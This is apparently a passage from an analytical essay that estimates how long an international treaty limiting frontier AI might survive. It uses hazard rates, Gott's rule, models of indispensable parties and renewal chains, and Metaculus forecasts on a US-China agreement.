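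This depends on giving some probability to very low hazards. If a forecaster is certain that an AI agreement's hazard is at least, say, 2% a year, its chance of survival eventually falls about as fast as it would at a constant 2%. Someone who thinks AI rivalry makes every agreement at least somewhat fragile should therefore expect few to last a century, even without knowing the exact hazard.

### Gott's rule and the Lindy effect

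The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last longer in future. A book that has been in print for 300 years will probably stay in print longer than one published three years ago. Ord shows that this can happen even if the thing isn't getting more robust.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached a similar rule from the idea that, without evidence to the contrary, we should assume we are seeing something at a typical moment in its life. If every moment is equally likely, something of age a has the following chance of lasting at least x more years:

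a / (a + x)

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force for 56 years, so its chance of lasting another 50 is 56/106, or about 53%. Ord says Gott has applied this method with considerable success to how long Broadway plays run and how long world leaders stay in power.

The rule fails for an agreement that doesn't exist yet, because its age is zero and the formula gives it no chance of survival. Even a day after signing, the formula would give it only about one chance in 18,000 of lasting another 50 years. The rule also depends on people asking about an agreement at a random moment in its life, but they would be asking about this one because it was new.

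A related rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace avoids the zero, but its forecast depends on the unit of time used. After n trials without a failure, it gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next trial fails. For a new agreement n is zero, so the chance of getting through m periods is 1/(m + 1). The same agreement therefore has a 2% chance of lasting 50 years when counting in years, but a 17% chance when counting in decades.

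In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord says that the Lindy estimate can be a good start when little other information is available, and perhaps the best one when only age is known. But a proposed AI agreement has no age yet, and forecasters may already know its members, terms and inspection methods.

The Lindy effect could still help forecast how much longer an agreement will last once it has survived for a while, but only if the risk of it ending doesn't rise too quickly. Ord finds that a version of the effect remains when this hazard grows as a power of time and its scale is uncertain, but disappears when the hazard grows exponentially. As algorithms improve, a fixed computing limit becomes exponentially looser in effect. If the hazard grew the same way, twenty years of survival would be much weaker evidence that the agreement would last another twenty.

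### Agreements that need every party

The calculations so far treat the agreement as a single thing with one hazard. Another approach is to start with the parties it can't do without. If there are n of these and each has a chance q of leaving in any year, then

S(t) = (1 − q)^(nt)

Suppose q is 0.5%. Most of Helfer's counts of treaty withdrawals imply a lower rate, 0.1% to 0.3% a year, but those counts include many treaties that require little of their members.

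| Parties the agreement can't lose | Illustrative chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 8% |

Scher and colleagues build their draft around the United States and China, so at least those two parties would be indispensable. A few countries that make advanced chips or chipmaking equipment might be too. If there were five indispensable parties, a 90% chance that all of them stay for 50 years would require each one's chance of leaving in a given year to be no more than about 0.04%, or one in 2,400.

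These figures cover only departures. An agreement could also lapse, or a party could stay in and cheat. But multiplying these figures by the survival rates for alliances or organizations would count some departures twice, because those rates already include some endings caused by departures.

The formula also assumes that one party's decision doesn't affect another's, which is false if departures are contagious. An agreement of five parties might be able to survive the loss of any one of them, but not two. If each party has a 0.5% chance of leaving each year, regardless of what the others do, the agreement has a 69% chance of lasting 50 years. If the first departure raises each remaining party's yearly chance of leaving to 2%, the agreement's chance of lasting 50 years falls to about 41%. If the first departure raises it to 10%, the agreement's chance is about 30%, hardly better than if it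 had needed all five parties from the start.

When every party is indispensable, the first departure ends the agreement, so later departures don't affect how long it lasts. But suspicion can spread before anyone leaves. A government that expects its rival to leave may decide to leave first, which would make the 0.5% for each of them too low. Past exits are little help in estimating how strong this effect would be.

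Parties that respond to the same events can have the opposite effect. If each of the five still has a 0.5% chance of leaving each year but they always leave together, the 50-year chance is 78%, instead of the 29% expected if they decided independently. Countries that coordinate their AI policy might behave a little like this. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the United States and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains in November 2026. (SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.) If such a group joined an AI limit, its members' decisions to stay or leave would probably not be independent.

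### Chains of renewed agreements

An agreement might last fifty years as five ten-year terms. Suppose it has a 95% chance of getting through each term without collapsing. At the end of a term, there is a 70% chance the parties renew it unchanged, a 20% chance they replace it with a successor that has different provisions, and a 10% chance it lapses. The successor then has the same odds.

The chance of completing all five terms is 0.95^5, or 77%. The chance of passing all four renewal dates depends on what counts as survival:

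| What counts as survival | Chance of passing each renewal date | Illustrative chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original agreement | 70% | 19% |
| The original, or a successor that keeps the limit as strict (half of successors) | 80% | 32% |
| The original or any successor | 90% | 51% |

So the same set of events gives a forecast of 19% or 51%. The middle row is probably the most useful for anyone worried about dangerous AI.

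The forecast from international organizations also rises if successors count as survival. About half of the deaths in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data were replacements or mergers or had an unknown cause. If the same proportion applied in a decade like the 1990s, leaving out those deaths would lower the death rate from 18% to about 9% and raise the chance of lasting 50 years from 37% to 62%. That 62% is probably too high for an AI agreement, because states seldom replace the security organizations they close.

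The model leaves out gaps between agreements. In nuclear arms control, a later treaty sometimes arrived years after the earlier one had expired. A chain of agreements with a three-year gap would look successful in a dataset, but three years might be enough to train an AI model that the limit was meant to prevent.

### Published forecasts

The published forecasts are mostly about whether states will sign an AI agreement. Several come from Metaculus, an online platform that combines the predictions of its users.

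In June 2026, Metaculus gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029 (listed with the question *US restricts compute before 2026?*). That month it also gave a 5% chance that they would sign a treaty limiting artificial general intelligence before 2030. The second probability is lower despite the later deadline, perhaps because that question requires a treaty.

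The chances are higher for a treaty that only "controls or monitors" AI development. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* asks whether the United States and China will sign one, and *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) asks whether they will be parties to one. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* gives later figures for both.

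| Date of forecast | Event | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | US and China sign | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| August 2025 | US and China sign | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| July 2025 | US and China are parties | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| August 2025 | US and China are parties | 16% | 25% | – |

The forecasts for signing fell a lot in seven months, but only 19 people had contributed to the January figures, so a few new predictions could have moved them. Small groups are a common problem with these questions. In a workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an average of only five or six people answered each question. The organizers warned that the results had low to moderate resilience, meaning new information could easily change them.

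None of these forecasts covers how long a treaty would last, which is a conditional question because it matters only if states sign one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that prediction markets have been slow to offer conditional questions, partly because they have to refund everyone when the condition isn't met. AI forecasters can answer as many as people like. They now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional ones. Forecasts about the next 50 years also can't build much of a track record, since nobody can score them for decades.

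A rough estimate multiplies the chance that states sign a treaty by the chance that it then survives. If the chance of signing before 2030 is 5%, and the treaty's annual risk of ending is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, its chance of lasting 30 years once signed is about 39%. The chance of both is then 5% × 39%, or about 2%. This figure is illustrative and leaves out treaties signed after 2029, which could be more likely.

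Events could also quickly change the chance of signing. In a survey for the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, more than 70% of respondents thought a serious AI accident would make AI governance more coherent by 2035, but 53% thought a US-China conflict would fragment it.

The talks of late 2026 gave only slight reasons to raise the forecasts. The emergency channel for AI incidents that American and Chinese officials had discussed in September was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* then reported, citing the US Treasury Secretary, that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. It noted that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. An unwritten understanding isn't a treaty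 under the Vienna Convention's definition, and it would be hard to tell later when it had ended. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

### Planning for renewal and for failure

In most of these examples, an agreement meant to last 50 years is more likely to end early than to last, so negotiators should decide before signing what happens if it ends. If the annual hazard is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, the agreement has a 37% chance of ending in the first ten years. That is more than half of its total chance of ending within 50 years, so a plan that takes a decade to prepare would often come too late.

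Such a plan could keep inspectors in data centres for some time after the limits end, so that each government can see whether the others are racing. It could also include a draft of a successor agreement. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds that states founded many more organizations in the years just after each world war. If an AI accident or a war ended one agreement, governments might soon be willing to sign another, and a finished draft would save time.

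An agreement that ends early can still be worth having. In the same example, agreements are in force for an average of about 25 of the first 50 years, although only 31% last all 50. If the aim is to give researchers more time, each year in force has some value. If a single lapse could lead to an irreversible catastrophe, the 31% chance of lasting all 50 years matters much more than the average.

In the ten-year chain, where any successor counts as survival, halving the risk that each renewal fails raises the chance of lasting 50 years from 51% to 63%. Halving the risk of collapse during each term raises it only to 58%. This comparison depends on the invented rates, but it suggests that negotiators should start renewal talks years before a term ends and keep the old limits in force until the talks finish.

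The design of an agreement also partly determines how many of its parties are indispensable. An agreement can have many members without depending on all of them, for example if several countries could each supply the inspectors or replace lost funding. Requiring an emergency meeting after a member leaves could give the others a reason to wait before leaving too. But if every member has to consent to each renewal, every member becomes indispensable, including those whose AI industries are too small to threaten anyone.
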